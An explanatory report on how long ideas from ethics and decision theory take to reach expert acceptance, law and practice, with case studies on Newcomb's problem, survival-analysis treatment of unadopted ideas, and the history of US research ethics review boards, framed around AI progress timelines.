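# How Long New Ideas in Ethics and Philosophy Take to Be Accepted and Used

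## What is being timed, and why does it matter for AI?

Ideas from ethics and philosophy sometimes end up in law, medicine and government budgets, and the time this takes varies enormously. Kansas passed the first brain-death statute in 1970, two years after a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors consider a patient dead once the brain has permanently stopped working. In 2022, the British Parliament passed an act recognising animals as sentient (able to feel pain and pleasure), 233 years after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham published his argument that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer.

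Most of the ideas in this report come from two branches of philosophy, ethics and decision theory. Ethics is the study of what people ought to do and whose interests they ought to count. Decision theory is the study of how to choose well, given what one wants and believes, when the outcome is uncertain. Most work in both fields never leaves universities, but a hospital ethics board or a finance ministry may use some of it every week without anyone there thinking of it as philosophy.

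A single figure for how long a new idea takes to be accepted and used, such as "about forty years", means very little unless whoever quotes it also says which events mark the start and the end.

### The stages an idea passes through

In the simplest account, someone states an idea. Other specialists argue about it, often for decades, and usually change it along the way. Most of them come to accept some version of it. A legislature, court or regulator turns that version into a rule, and eventually the people it applies to start behaving differently.

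Each of these stages gives a date, except the arguing, which is a stretch of time. The *start date* is the year in which someone first stated the idea clearly, in a form that later users drew on. The last condition is needed because nearly every idea has an ancient precursor, and a historian could otherwise make any idea look slow by counting from an early one.

The clock can stop at any of three points. *Expert acceptance* is when most specialists in the field endorse the idea. *Official adoption* is when a law, regulation, court or public body makes it binding or standard. *Change in practice* is when the people under the rule actually behave differently. Official adoption and change in practice can be far apart in time, since drivers, for example, may keep driving at their old speeds after a new speed limit takes effect.

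The *uptake lag* is the number of years between a stated start date and a stated endpoint. Suppose a philosopher publishes an argument in 1950, most specialists accept it by 1980, a legislature acts on it in 1995, and people mostly comply by 2005. The lag is 30, 45 or 55 years, depending on the endpoint. Now suppose someone finds the same argument in a pamphlet from 1920. Each lag grows by 30 years if the philosopher had read the pamphlet, but stays the same if nobody had.

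An *open case* is an idea that has not yet reached the endpoint, so we know only that its lag is longer than its present age. Leaving out open cases, as a list of famous moral successes does, makes uptake look faster than it is. Suppose ten ideas were first stated in 2000. Three became law, after 5, 10 and 15 years, and the other seven had not become law by 2026. The average lag among the three successes is ten years, but most of the ten ideas will take more than 26 years, if they become law at all.

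### When practice comes first

In real cases, practice often comes before theory. Merchants in Italian ports bought and sold marine insurance in the fourteenth century, some three hundred years before mathematicians worked out a theory of probability, let alone a theory of rational choice under risk. A judge with a dispute to settle, or a doctor with a patient on a ventilator, has to act now. A later theory may explain why they were right or show that they were wrong. In such cases the lag from statement to practice is negative, which is a fair sign that the idea systematized an existing practice.

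Lawmakers can get ahead of the experts too. One reason is that they rarely need a whole theory, only a *mid-level principle*, a rule specific enough to act on that people can accept for different underlying reasons. "Don't experiment on people without their consent" is an example. One person accepts it because of individual rights, another on religious grounds, and a third because research without consent tends to go badly. A legislature can adopt the rule even though these people disagree about the reasons for it.

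An idea can also go unused for a long time and then be adopted very quickly. This often follows a *triggering event*, which is a scandal, disaster or new technology that forces a decision and brings an existing idea into use. A lag of fifty years may then consist of forty-eight years in which nobody with power had to make a decision, followed by two years of hurried work. *Moral revolutions*, such as the abolition of slavery, are large and fairly rapid changes in what a society treats as morally permissible. They can't be timed neatly from a single start date to a single statute.

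An uptake lag is only an interval, so a law that came after an argument wasn't necessarily a result of it.

### The argument from AI timescales

These intervals would interest historians anyway, but they now also matter in practice because of an argument about artificial intelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Advanced AI raises ethical and decision-theoretic questions on which people will have to act.
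2. They may have to act on some of them within about ten years.
3. In the past, answers to questions of this kind have usually taken longer than ten years to get from first statement to official adoption.

So either the work starts early enough, or uptake goes faster than it used to, or people make the decisions without having the answers.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. One ethical question is whether an AI system could have interests that count morally and, if so, what protection the law should give it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that societies may soon need laws and norms on this. Some of the details are strange. A program can run as thousands of nearly identical copies, so giving each copy a vote would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

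As a decision-theoretic example, suppose an AI system must decide whether to keep a bargain with an exact copy of itself, and cheating gets it a slightly better result whatever the copy does. One school of decision theorists recommends cheating, because the choice has no effect on what the copy does. Another recommends keeping the bargain, because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice, and both end up worse off if they both cheat than if they both keep it. Philosophers have argued over cases like this for more than fifty years, and the question is still open.

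"Will have to act" is a weaker claim than "will have to find the right answer". A company that permanently deletes an old model acts as though this harms nobody, whether or not anyone there considered the question.

### How fast AI is moving

The second premise is a forecast. The measurement people cite most often to support it is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on tasks largely in software and AI research, then calculated the task length, in human time, at which a model's success rate fell to one half. The best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had measured time horizons of up to 27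 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold every year.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, meaning a system that can advance AI research under human supervision. At the start of December 2026, that was about fifteen months away, less time than passed between the Harvard report and the Kansas statute. A company's own target deserves some skepticism, although OpenAI reports that it met its previous one, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

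Some forecasters expect even faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The group's most bullish member had previously put even odds on the first milestone arriving before 2029, so a single update can move such forecasts by about a year.

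ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's time-horizon analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI agents also do worse on real work inside companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared company data of this sort with extrapolations from METR's benchmark, using the time horizon at which agents succeed on 80 percent of tasks. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's real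 work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months each would delay the forecast by only a year and a half. Naam's more serious objection is that the real-world figure is also growing more slowly, so the gap widens over time. If that continues, the delay could be much longer than eighteen months, and nobody yet knows how much longer. Even so, only a very large slowdown would make ten years seem an unreasonably short period to plan for.

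These figures measure what AI systems can do, mostly on tasks where someone can check the result. They don't measure when anyone will need an answer in ethics. The pressure to decide comes later, when companies and governments use the systems, or earlier, if they set precedents now that prove hard to undo. "Within about ten years" roughly allows for both.

### Three ways out, and what history can test

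Starting early is less hopeless than it sounds, because the lag is measured from an idea's start date, not from when somebody applies it to AI. Arguments about which creatures can suffer, or about how to act when experts disagree, have been in circulation for decades or centuries, so part of their lag has already passed. An idea that nobody has stated yet still has its whole lag ahead, and some of the later steps are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and they doubt that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would necessarily shorten that by much.

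Faster uptake could come from more people and money, or from AI systems that do some of the philosophy themselves. The general pace of AI progress is a poor guide to how soon AI could do this, because philosophical answers are among the hardest to check automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

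Societies usually decide without answers, and this isn't always a disaster. Much depends on whether they can reverse the decision. A legislature can revise a badly drafted rule on AI companions the following year, but granting political rights to a very large population of digital minds would probably be irreversible.

Only the third premise is about the past, so it is the only one that the histories of brain death, animal law, research ethics, health economics and abolition can test directly. They also show whether anyone has made uptake faster, and how. They offer little evidence about the second premise, because records of old ideas don't show when a given AI system will arrive.

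The third premise is also a bit too crude. Brain death shows that answers don't always take longer than a decade, and whether they usually do depends on which ideas are sampled, how many unresolved cases are left out, and which event is chosen as the end point. Which past cases the AI questions resemble matters too. In 1968 doctors had patients on ventilators and surgeons needed organs for transplants, so officials could not easily put off the question of brain death. Legislators in Bentham's day faced no such pressure. If AI forces decisions as the ventilator did, the short lags are the better guide to how long answers will take, though officials may decide quickly and still decide badly.

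## When does a philosophical idea count as accepted?

Unlike a statute, expert acceptance of a philosophical idea has no official date, so a historian who wants one has to choose a measurable proxy. The main candidates are surveys of specialists, counts of citations and textbook pages, statutes, public opinion polls, and audits of what people do. These can give dates decades apart for the same idea.

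### What each measure misses

Surveys of philosophers are the most direct measure of acceptance, but there are very few. In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report one they ran in late 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research. They asked the regular faculty of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, thirty questions, and 931 of 1,972 people (47.2 percent) answered. In 2020 they asked a much broader group of 7,685 philosophers up to 100 questions, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey.

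Two surveys eleven years apart can't show when philosophers came to accept an idea if they did so before 2009. The 2009 sample also leaned heavily towards analytic philosophy, the style dominant in English-speaking universities, and the multiple-choice format is crude. Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the answers often overlapped and left out some views.

A majority among specialists may just reflect who chose to specialize. Among philosophers who took a side in 2020, 78 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17 percent of other philosophers. It seems more likely that people who already believe in God are drawn to the subject than that the specialists know better.

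For older periods, historians must rely on what people at the time said their colleagues thought, which is risky. When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, they also asked them to predict the results, and the predictions were typically quite inaccurate. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that a view becomes received wisdom when most people believe that most people believe it. If so, philosophers could treat an idea as settled for years while most of them privately rejected it.

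Citation counts go further back, but they measure attention rather than acceptance. A paper refuting an argument adds to that argument's citation count, and people stop citing the original source once an idea is familiar enough. Textbooks have a similar problem, since an author may give a puzzle a whole chapter because nobody has solved it. Citations and textbooks are more useful for dating the start of an idea, because they show which earlier texts later writers drew on.

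Statutes have precise dates, but each covers one jurisdiction and legislators can reverse it. France abolished slavery in 1794, Napoleon restored it a few years later, and France abolished it again in 1848. French abolition can correctly be dated to either year, a difference of 54 years.

Public polls measure the opinions of people who mostly haven't read the argument, and their answers may have little to do with how they live. The same is true of philosophers' answers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 26 percent accepted or leaned towards vegetarianism and another 18 percent towards veganism, but these figures don't show what the respondents ate. Finding that out requires an audit, which is expensive and still can't distinguish people who were persuaded from people who switched because the alternatives had become cheaper.

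### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a good test of these measures because philosophers have debated it intensively and it has a clear start date. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick explained it again for a general audience in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 installment of Gardner's *Scientific American* column.

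You have two closed boxes in front of you. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted yours. It put $1 million in the second box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both.

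| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The case for taking one box uses expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. If the being is right with probability p, one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and both boxes are worth $1,000 × p + $1,001,000 × (1 − p). One box has the higher expected value whenever p is above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. At 99 percent accuracy, one box is worth $990,000 on average and two boxes are worth $11,000.

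The argument for taking both boxes relies on dominance, the principle that you should choose an option that leaves you better off however the facts turn out. The being has already filled the second box or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that. In each column of the table, taking both gets you an extra $1,000.

Nozick favoured taking both boxes, and defended this with a parallel case. A man knows that his father was one of two men, one of whom died young of a hereditary disease. The gene for the disease also gives carriers a taste for scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career can't change who the man's father was. He thought the choice of boxes can't change what is in them either.

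Nozick admitted that resembling a clear case isn't enough to settle an unclear one, and that whoever draws the parallel has to explain why the second case is less clear. One-boxers reply that people who reason like Nozick predictably go home with $1,000. Most two-boxers agree, but think the game rewards irrational people.

The two sides have since become rival theories. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and *causal decision theory* recommends the act that does most to bring about a good result. The two theories recommend opposite acts for the AI system bargaining with its exact copy.

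The surveys gave these results, in percent:

| | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, everyone with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 21.3 | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| Two boxes | 31.4 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| Other | 47.4 | 48.7 | 30.8 |

The split between one-boxers and two-boxers barely changed in eleven years. Among those who chose a side, about 60 percent were two-boxers in 2009 and about 61 percent in 2020. The answers of people who took both surveys also changed little. One-boxing is ten points higher in the last column than in the first because the last column leaves out 714 people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough, whereas the other two columns count such people under "other".

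Philosophers as a whole show no sign of converging on a solution to Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's remark in the original paper that people "seem to divide almost evenly", which is still roughly true. Counting citations or textbook pages would make the idea look very successful, because philosophers have accepted it as a problem, but would not reveal that they haven't accepted a solution.

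Decision theorists are less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the survey, reports that 73 percent of the 48 who answered took both boxes and 21 percent took one. If a bare majority of specialists is enough for expert acceptance, two-boxing had it by 2020, a lag of at most 51 years. Calling the question settled would be premature, since the group is small and a fifth of it takes the opposite view, but anyone who calls it open should say that they are using a stricter standard than a majority.

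Lay opinion went the other way. Of the first 148 *Scientific American* readers to write in about the problem, 89 would take only the second box and 37 would take both. The rest recommended cheating or objected to the set-up. These readers chose to write in, so they are weak evidence about the public, but a historian who used them as a proxy for experts would have been wrong about which answer experts favoured.

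The disagreement may have lasted partly because hardly anyone has had to resolve it. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 book of the same name, mentions monetary policy and elections as places where realistic versions of the problem might arise. But in most ordinary decisions the two theories lead to the same choice, so governments could build cost-benefit analysis on expected utility theory without choosing between them.

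Even complete agreement wouldn't show that the experts were right. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros define progress in philosophy as philosophers coming to hold more true views. On that definition, a field could go backwards by converging on a mistake, even if its uptake lag was short.

### The seventy-year estimate

Few people have tried to estimate the lag in general. Liberty Fund's *Changing Core Beliefs Takes a Long Time*, a short 2015 essay from an online forum on the history of political thought, looks at three cases and gets about seventy years for each. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. Rousseau published *The Social Contract*, which attacks slavery, in 1762, and Britain abolished slavery in its empire in 1833. Marx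 and Engels published *The Communist Manifesto* in 1848, and the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917.

The lags are 70, 71 and 69 years. (The essay gives 72 for the second, a subtraction error.) Other reasonable dates would give lags that differ more, so the close match is weak evidence of a general law.

| Idea | Essay's dates | Lag | Other defensible dates | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 1776 to 1846 | 70 | Smith to the Anglo-French trade treaty, 1786 | 10 |
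| | | | Ricardo's essay on grain imports, 1815, to repeal | 31 |
| Abolition | 1762 to 1833 | 71 | Rousseau to the first French abolition, 1794 | 32 |
| | | | Rousseau to abolition in Brazil, 1888 | 126 |
| Marxism | 1848 to 1917 | 69 | *Manifesto* to the German Social Democrats' Marxist programme, 1891 | 43 |
| | | | Marx's *Capital*, 1867, to the revolution | 50 |

The abolition dates are the most informative because the essay itself supplies them, though not the intervals between them. It also mentions Britain's ban on the slave trade in 1807 and the Thirteenth Amendment in the United States in 1865, which came 45 and 103 years after the Rousseau start date of 1762. The essay uses 1833 as a "benchmark" for European opinion and says it chose Rousseau for convenience. That start date is also questionable, because British abolitionists owed at least as much to Quaker writers such as Anthony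 Benezet, whose 1771 book on the slave trade Thomas Clarkson used in his campaign. Counting from Benezet's book to 1833 gives 62 years.

The endpoints also measure different things. Repealing a tariff takes a parliamentary majority, whereas a revolution needs much less agreement. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the Russian election held a few weeks after they seized power. The essay concedes that 1917 is a problematic date for a change in popular opinion. It is the date of official adoption, which was imposed by force.

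Seventy years is about a human lifespan. The essay suggests that people may almost never change their deepest beliefs, and that opinion shifts only as younger generations replace older ones.

Generational replacement happens, but it doesn't by itself predict a seventy-year lag. Suppose everyone becomes an adult at 20, dies at 70 and never changes their mind as an adult, and suppose every new adult accepts the new idea. Then half of adults accept the idea after 25 years, and all of them after 50. For the lag to be longer, new adults have to accept the idea gradually. If the share who accept it rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over seventy years, the idea takes 60 years to reach a majority. The lag therefore depends mostly on how quickly young people accept the idea, which still needs explaining. Seventy years also matches a modern lifespan better than an early nineteenth-century one.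 Life expectancy at birth in England was then about forty, although people who survived childhood usually lived much longer.

Generational replacement alone doesn't explain when countries abolished slavery, because countries with similar lifespans did so at different times. France abolished it 32 years after *The Social Contract* was published in 1762, when many adults from that year were still alive. It then reversed the abolition within a decade, far too soon for one generation to have replaced another.

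The PhilPapers surveys give the theory some support, at least among philosophers. On most questions, the balance of opinion among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020 moved by less than two points, though this is a net figure, so switches in opposite directions cancel out. Departments changed differently from individuals, and younger faculty account for much of that difference. On some questions, the people who answered both times moved more. For example, they shifted 5.9 points towards letting a runaway trolley kill five people rather than diverting it to kill one.

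Younger philosophers were also more likely to endorse veganism in 2020. This could be an early stage of generational replacement, or philosophers may drop the view as they get older. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a survey that follows the same people for decades.

### Counting ideas that nobody has adopted yet

All three of the essay's cases are ideas that gained acceptance, so its estimate leaves out ideas whose acceptance is still undecided. This selection bias would distort the estimate even if no one disputed the dates.

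In an invented sample of five ideas, legislatures adopted three, after 2, 13 and 33 years. The other two are still unadopted after 50 and 57 years (Newcomb's problem turned 57 in 2026). The average lag for the three adopted ideas is (2 + 13 + 33) / 3 = 16 years, but the other two have already gone unadopted for more than three times that long.

The average is at least 31 years, calculated by treating the open cases as if legislatures had adopted them today. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes the open cases without assuming adoption dates for them. It estimates the share of ideas still unadopted after each length of time.

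1. Put all the lags and present ages in order, and mark which cases are open.
2. At each adoption, count the ideas that were still unadopted just before it and that someone has followed for at least that long.
3. Work out the fraction of those ideas that got past that point without adoption.
4. Multiply the fractions together as you go.

| Years since first statement | Unadopted just before | Adopted | Fraction remaining | Estimated share still unadopted |
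|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 33 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 40% |

The median lag is the time it takes for the share of ideas still unadopted to fall to half or below. Here it is 33 years, about twice the average for the ideas that were adopted. The method can't give an average for all five ideas, because the curve stops at 40 percent and nobody knows when, or whether, the last two will be adopted.

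In this sample, you could have found the median by putting the five ideas in order and taking the middle one. The method becomes useful when an open case is young. If we added a sixth idea, ten years old and still unadopted, it would count among the ideas at risk at year 2, making the first fraction 5/6, and would drop out of the count before year 13. The final share would be 42 percent instead of 40. The calculation would include the young idea's ten years of evidence without counting it as a failure for being new.

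The result is fragile because there are so few cases. The median is the lag of a single idea, and if that idea were still open, there would be no median. The calculation also assumes that open cases will be adopted at the same rate as older ideas that had waited equally long. This is doubtful in philosophy, where some proposals are rivals. If one-boxing is eventually generally accepted, two-boxing never will be, so it would be odd to treat two-boxing as an idea that is slow to be accepted.

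The method also can't correct for ideas missing from the list. Suppose the historian overlooked five more proposals from fifty years ago that nobody adopted and everyone has since forgotten. Including them raises the estimated share still unadopted after 33 years from 40 to 70 percent, and one can then say only that the median exceeds fifty years. To avoid this, a historian would have to draw up the list without knowing the outcomes, for example by taking every practical proposal in the 1970 volumes of a few ethics journals and tracing what became of each.

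## How did research scandals lead to ethics review boards?

Rules protecting people in medical experiments are easier to date than most moral ideas because nearly every step produced an official document. In the United States, researchers experimenting on people must usually get approval from an *institutional review board*, a committee that checks the study's risks and how the researchers will obtain consent. The government was already requiring these boards five years before a national commission published its ethical principles. Fordham University's *IRB History* gives the usual account, in which abuses came to light, the commission published its principles, and the government then based its regulations on them.

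### Rules that few people followed

Germany had written rules requiring consent before the Nazis took power. A Prussian directive of 1900 covered medical interventions that weren't meant to diagnose, treat or immunize. It barred doctors from performing them on minors or mentally incompetent people, and required "unambiguous consent" from everyone else after an explanation of the possible harms. In 1931, the German interior minister issued national guidelines that also required consent (Fons-Martinez, Murciano-Gamborino and colleagues, 2024, *Evolution of informed consent in research*). Nazi doctors ignored the guidelines, according to *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* (Raper, 2025).

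In 1916, the physiologist Walter Cannon asked the American Medical Association to require consent in research. The association refused, arguing that the problem was a few dishonest researchers and that trust would work better than regulation.

In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg ruled on 23 defendants, 20 of them doctors, charged over experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for a permissible experiment, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first was the subject's voluntary consent. One scholar cited by Fons-Martinez and colleagues traces six of the ten conditions to the 1931 German guidelines, which the code doesn't mention. No country has ever adopted the code as law. Many American researchers thought it didn't apply to them because it was a response to Nazi crimes.

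Committee review is a separate idea from consent, and it began as an in-house procedure. In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, set up a review panel at its own research hospital. In 1964 the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a code for doctors doing research, but the code didn't require independent committees until its 1975 revision.

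In February 1966 the US Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, told universities that it would pay for research on people only if a committee of the researcher's colleagues had reviewed it. Four months later Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published an article describing 22 studies he considered unethical, many by respected researchers. The article came too late to have caused the 1966 policy, though people often credit it with starting American regulation. An earlier scandal probably mattered more. In 1963, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected chronically ill patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained.

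The policy had little force. Charles McCarthy, an NIH official who later ran the office responsible for it, said in an oral history interview with the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that the office had four staff and many other duties. Its director enforced the policy mainly by sending angry letters to universities.

### Tuskegee and the bargain of 1974

In July 1972 the reporter Jean Heller revealed an unethical Public Health Service study that became known as the Tuskegee study. Since 1932 the service had followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in rural Alabama, along with about 200 men without the disease for comparison. The men got free examinations, meals and burial insurance. Nobody told the men with syphilis their diagnosis, and the researchers withheld penicillin from them even after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s.

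McCarthy's boss asked him to write the government's defence. He replied in half a page that the government had no defence and could only promise to prevent a repetition.

Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission with the power to regulate research, modelled on the agency that polices American stock markets. NIH didn't want another agency regulating it, so it encouraged a rival bill from Congressman Paul Rogers that made the commission purely advisory. Kennedy agreed to support the Rogers bill if the health department issued regulations itself. The department published them on 30 May 1974, making review boards a binding condition of its research funding. President Nixon signed the National Research Act, which created the commission, on 12 July.

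By McCarthy's account, three people drafted the regulations in a rush. Two of them weren't on speaking terms, so he carried messages between them, and the department waived clearances that normally took about two years. The process may have been less hurried than he remembered, because Nagai, Nakazawa and Akabayashi (2022), in *The creation of the Belmont Report and its effect on ethical principles*, date a proposed version to October 1973, seven months earlier. The drafters mostly reworked a department policy from 1971, and they didn't need a moral theory to do it.

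The request for a moral theory was an afterthought. One afternoon, Rogers's staff asked McCarthy to list the commission's duties by the end of the day. He wrote down research on fetuses, prisoners, psychosurgery and other topics, then noticed that nothing connected them. McCarthy had trained in moral philosophy and theology, and minutes before the deadline he added a study of the ethical principles underlying research. Congress passed his wording unchanged.

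Another clause in the act probably did more to get the commission's work used. It required the department's secretary to accept each recommendation or publish reasons for rejecting it. McCarthy thought this requirement was why the commission succeeded where other advisory bodies had failed, since no secretary wanted to be on record disagreeing with an ethics commission.

### From eight principles to three

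The National Commission, as people came to call it, had eleven members, of whom five were scientists and the other six included lawyers and theologians. It took up fetal research first because the act had suspended that research until the commission reported. The fetal research rules that followed in August 1975 already contained three provisional principles: minimizing harm, treating people fairly, and respecting subjects by requiring informed consent.

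The commissioners discussed principles at length during a four-day meeting at the Belmont conference centre in February 1976. Karen Lebacqz, a theologian, proposed seven. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, suggested an eighth, the protection of the weak and powerless. Another commissioner, Joseph Brady, then reduced the list to beneficence, freedom and justice. In later discussions "freedom" became "respect for persons", and most of the original eight became parts of the final three.

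| Proposed at the meeting | Principle in the final report |
|---|---|
| Respect people's self-determination | Respect for persons |
| Protect the weak and powerless | Respect for persons |
| Benefit the individual subjects | Beneficence |
| Benefit other people, now or later | Beneficence |
| Minimize harm to the subjects | Beneficence |
| Minimize harm to other people | Beneficence |
| Share burdens and benefits fairly | Justice |
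| Compensate people (compensatory justice) | No clear place |

Toulmin wrote the first draft of the report, and the philosopher Tom Beauchamp then took over. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 HHS interview, Beauchamp recalled asking the staff director what the three principles meant. The director wasn't sure, doubted that the commissioners were either, and told Beauchamp it was his job to find out. Beauchamp suspected he got the assignment because he was new and nobody else wanted it.

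The commissioners found his draft too philosophical and had him remove the references to Kant and Mill. He estimated that all their formal discussions of the report would take up fewer than 100 pages of transcript.

The main philosophical dispute was over the principle of respect for persons. Beauchamp and Toulmin wanted it to mean respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions. The commissioners insisted that it also cover the protection of people who can't decide for themselves, such as young children. Beauchamp objected that protecting people from harm belongs under beneficence, and in 2004 he still called the principle a "mishmash". The commissioners approved the text in June 1978, and the government published it as the *Belmont Report* in April 1979.

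### Agreement without shared reasons

Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, writes that the commissioners came close to agreement on almost everything, including detailed recommendations, as long as they took one type of difficult case at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They disagreed when they tried to say which principles justified their conclusions, with Catholics giving Catholic reasons, humanists giving humanist ones, and so on. Toulmin concluded that the recommendations didn't really depend on the principles, since the commissioners were surer of the recommendations than of the principles.

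Toulmin had a stake in this conclusion. He and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, later wrote a book defending case-by-case moral reasoning. But McCarthy told a similar story about the commission's report on children. The Catholic theologian Richard McCormick had argued that parents may volunteer a child for low-risk research because contributing to society is part of a child's upbringing. According to McCarthy, the commission adopted everything McCormick recommended but left out his argument. McCarthy guessed that the drafters didn't want to put off Protestant and secular readers.

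The commissioners didn't agree on everything, and at least one dissented on research with children. Their agreement also didn't guarantee good recommendations. McCarthy thought the report on prisoners was the commission's weakest, and Beauchamp disliked it too.

### How much did the Belmont Report change?

HHS (2004) said that the Belmont Report's three principles "set the parameters" for the regulations still in force. Nagai and colleagues conclude instead that the report had no effect on the basic sections of the revised rules of January 1981. Among the people involved, Jonsen, Toulmin and McCarthy credited the report with influencing federal rules, while the commissioner Robert Levine and two senior staff members saw it as a general moral framework.

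McCarthy's account of the revision mostly supports Nagai and colleagues. His drafting group worked from about 125 specific recommendations in the commission's other reports, so the commission could strongly influence the rules even if its principles didn't. Other parts of the rules had no philosophical source. Ronald Reagan was about to take office after promising to cut regulation, so the drafters stayed up one night writing exemptions for low-risk research. They submitted the package as a reduction in regulation, and the outgoing secretary signed it.

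The *Belmont Report* may still have had some effect on the 1981 rules. Unlike the 1974 rules, they required boards to check that the selection of subjects was equitable, which is how the report applies its principle of justice. But the commission's separate report on review boards recommended the same check, so we can't tell from the wording of the rules which document the drafters relied on.

The report had a clearer influence through the paperwork for federal research money. Institutions that wanted this money had to promise in writing to follow the regulations. After McCarthy took over the office that handled these promises, the office also required each institution to name a set of ethical principles, and recommended Belmont's. He recalled that all but two or three institutions chose them. This would explain why nearly everyone on a review board became familiar with the report, even if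 it contributed little to the text of the regulations.

Nagai and colleagues do find a direct influence on gene therapy, the treatment of disease by altering a patient's genes. The commission had recommended that a national panel use the three principles to judge studies on children that a local board couldn't settle. In the 1980s an NIH working group that included the bioethicist LeRoy Walters took on this role for gene therapy. It asked researchers seven questions, including what harms and benefits they expected, how they would select patients fairly, and how they would obtain consent. The questions closely follow the three principles. NIH approved the first trial under this system in July 1990, eleven years after the *Belmont Report*. The principles may have had more effect on gene therapy because the field was new and the working group had no existing rules to revise.

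The basic rules took another decade to spread across the government. A presidential commission recommended in December 1981 that all federal agencies adopt a common version. The White House science office proposed one in 1986, and more than a dozen agencies adopted it in 1991 as the Common Rule. Hardly anyone still disputed the ethics by then, and agencies spent most of the ten years trying to agree on a text.

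### Do review boards protect people?

Review boards changed what researchers do. McCarthy remembered a time when drug companies paid doctors to try unproven drugs on patients who did not know they were in an experiment. Researchers now submit plans to a board and collect signed consent forms. It is much harder to establish whether these steps make participants safer.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says two federal agencies oversee about 2,300 boards. One aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. At those rates, inspectors would need about 17 years to visit every board once. The inspections check whether boards follow the regulations. Neither agency had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it.

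The two agencies held a public meeting on the problem the following year. The meeting summary, OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), reports the bioethicist Holly Taylor's view that nobody yet knows how to judge a board's effectiveness or compare boards. Luke Gelinas, who chairs a commercial review board, explained that the obvious method, counting injured participants, can mislead because people may be harmed by bad luck in a carefully reviewed study or happen to escape harm in a dangerous one that a careless board approved.

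Researchers at Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, examined ten tools for rating review boards and found that they focused on structure and procedure and generally neglected what happened to participants. In the talk *Defining and Advancing IRB Quality & Effectiveness*, Fernandez Lynch (2024) contrasted medicine, which ideally tests a treatment before using it, with policy, where a scandal leads to a plausible fix and data come later, if at all. She put review boards in the second group.

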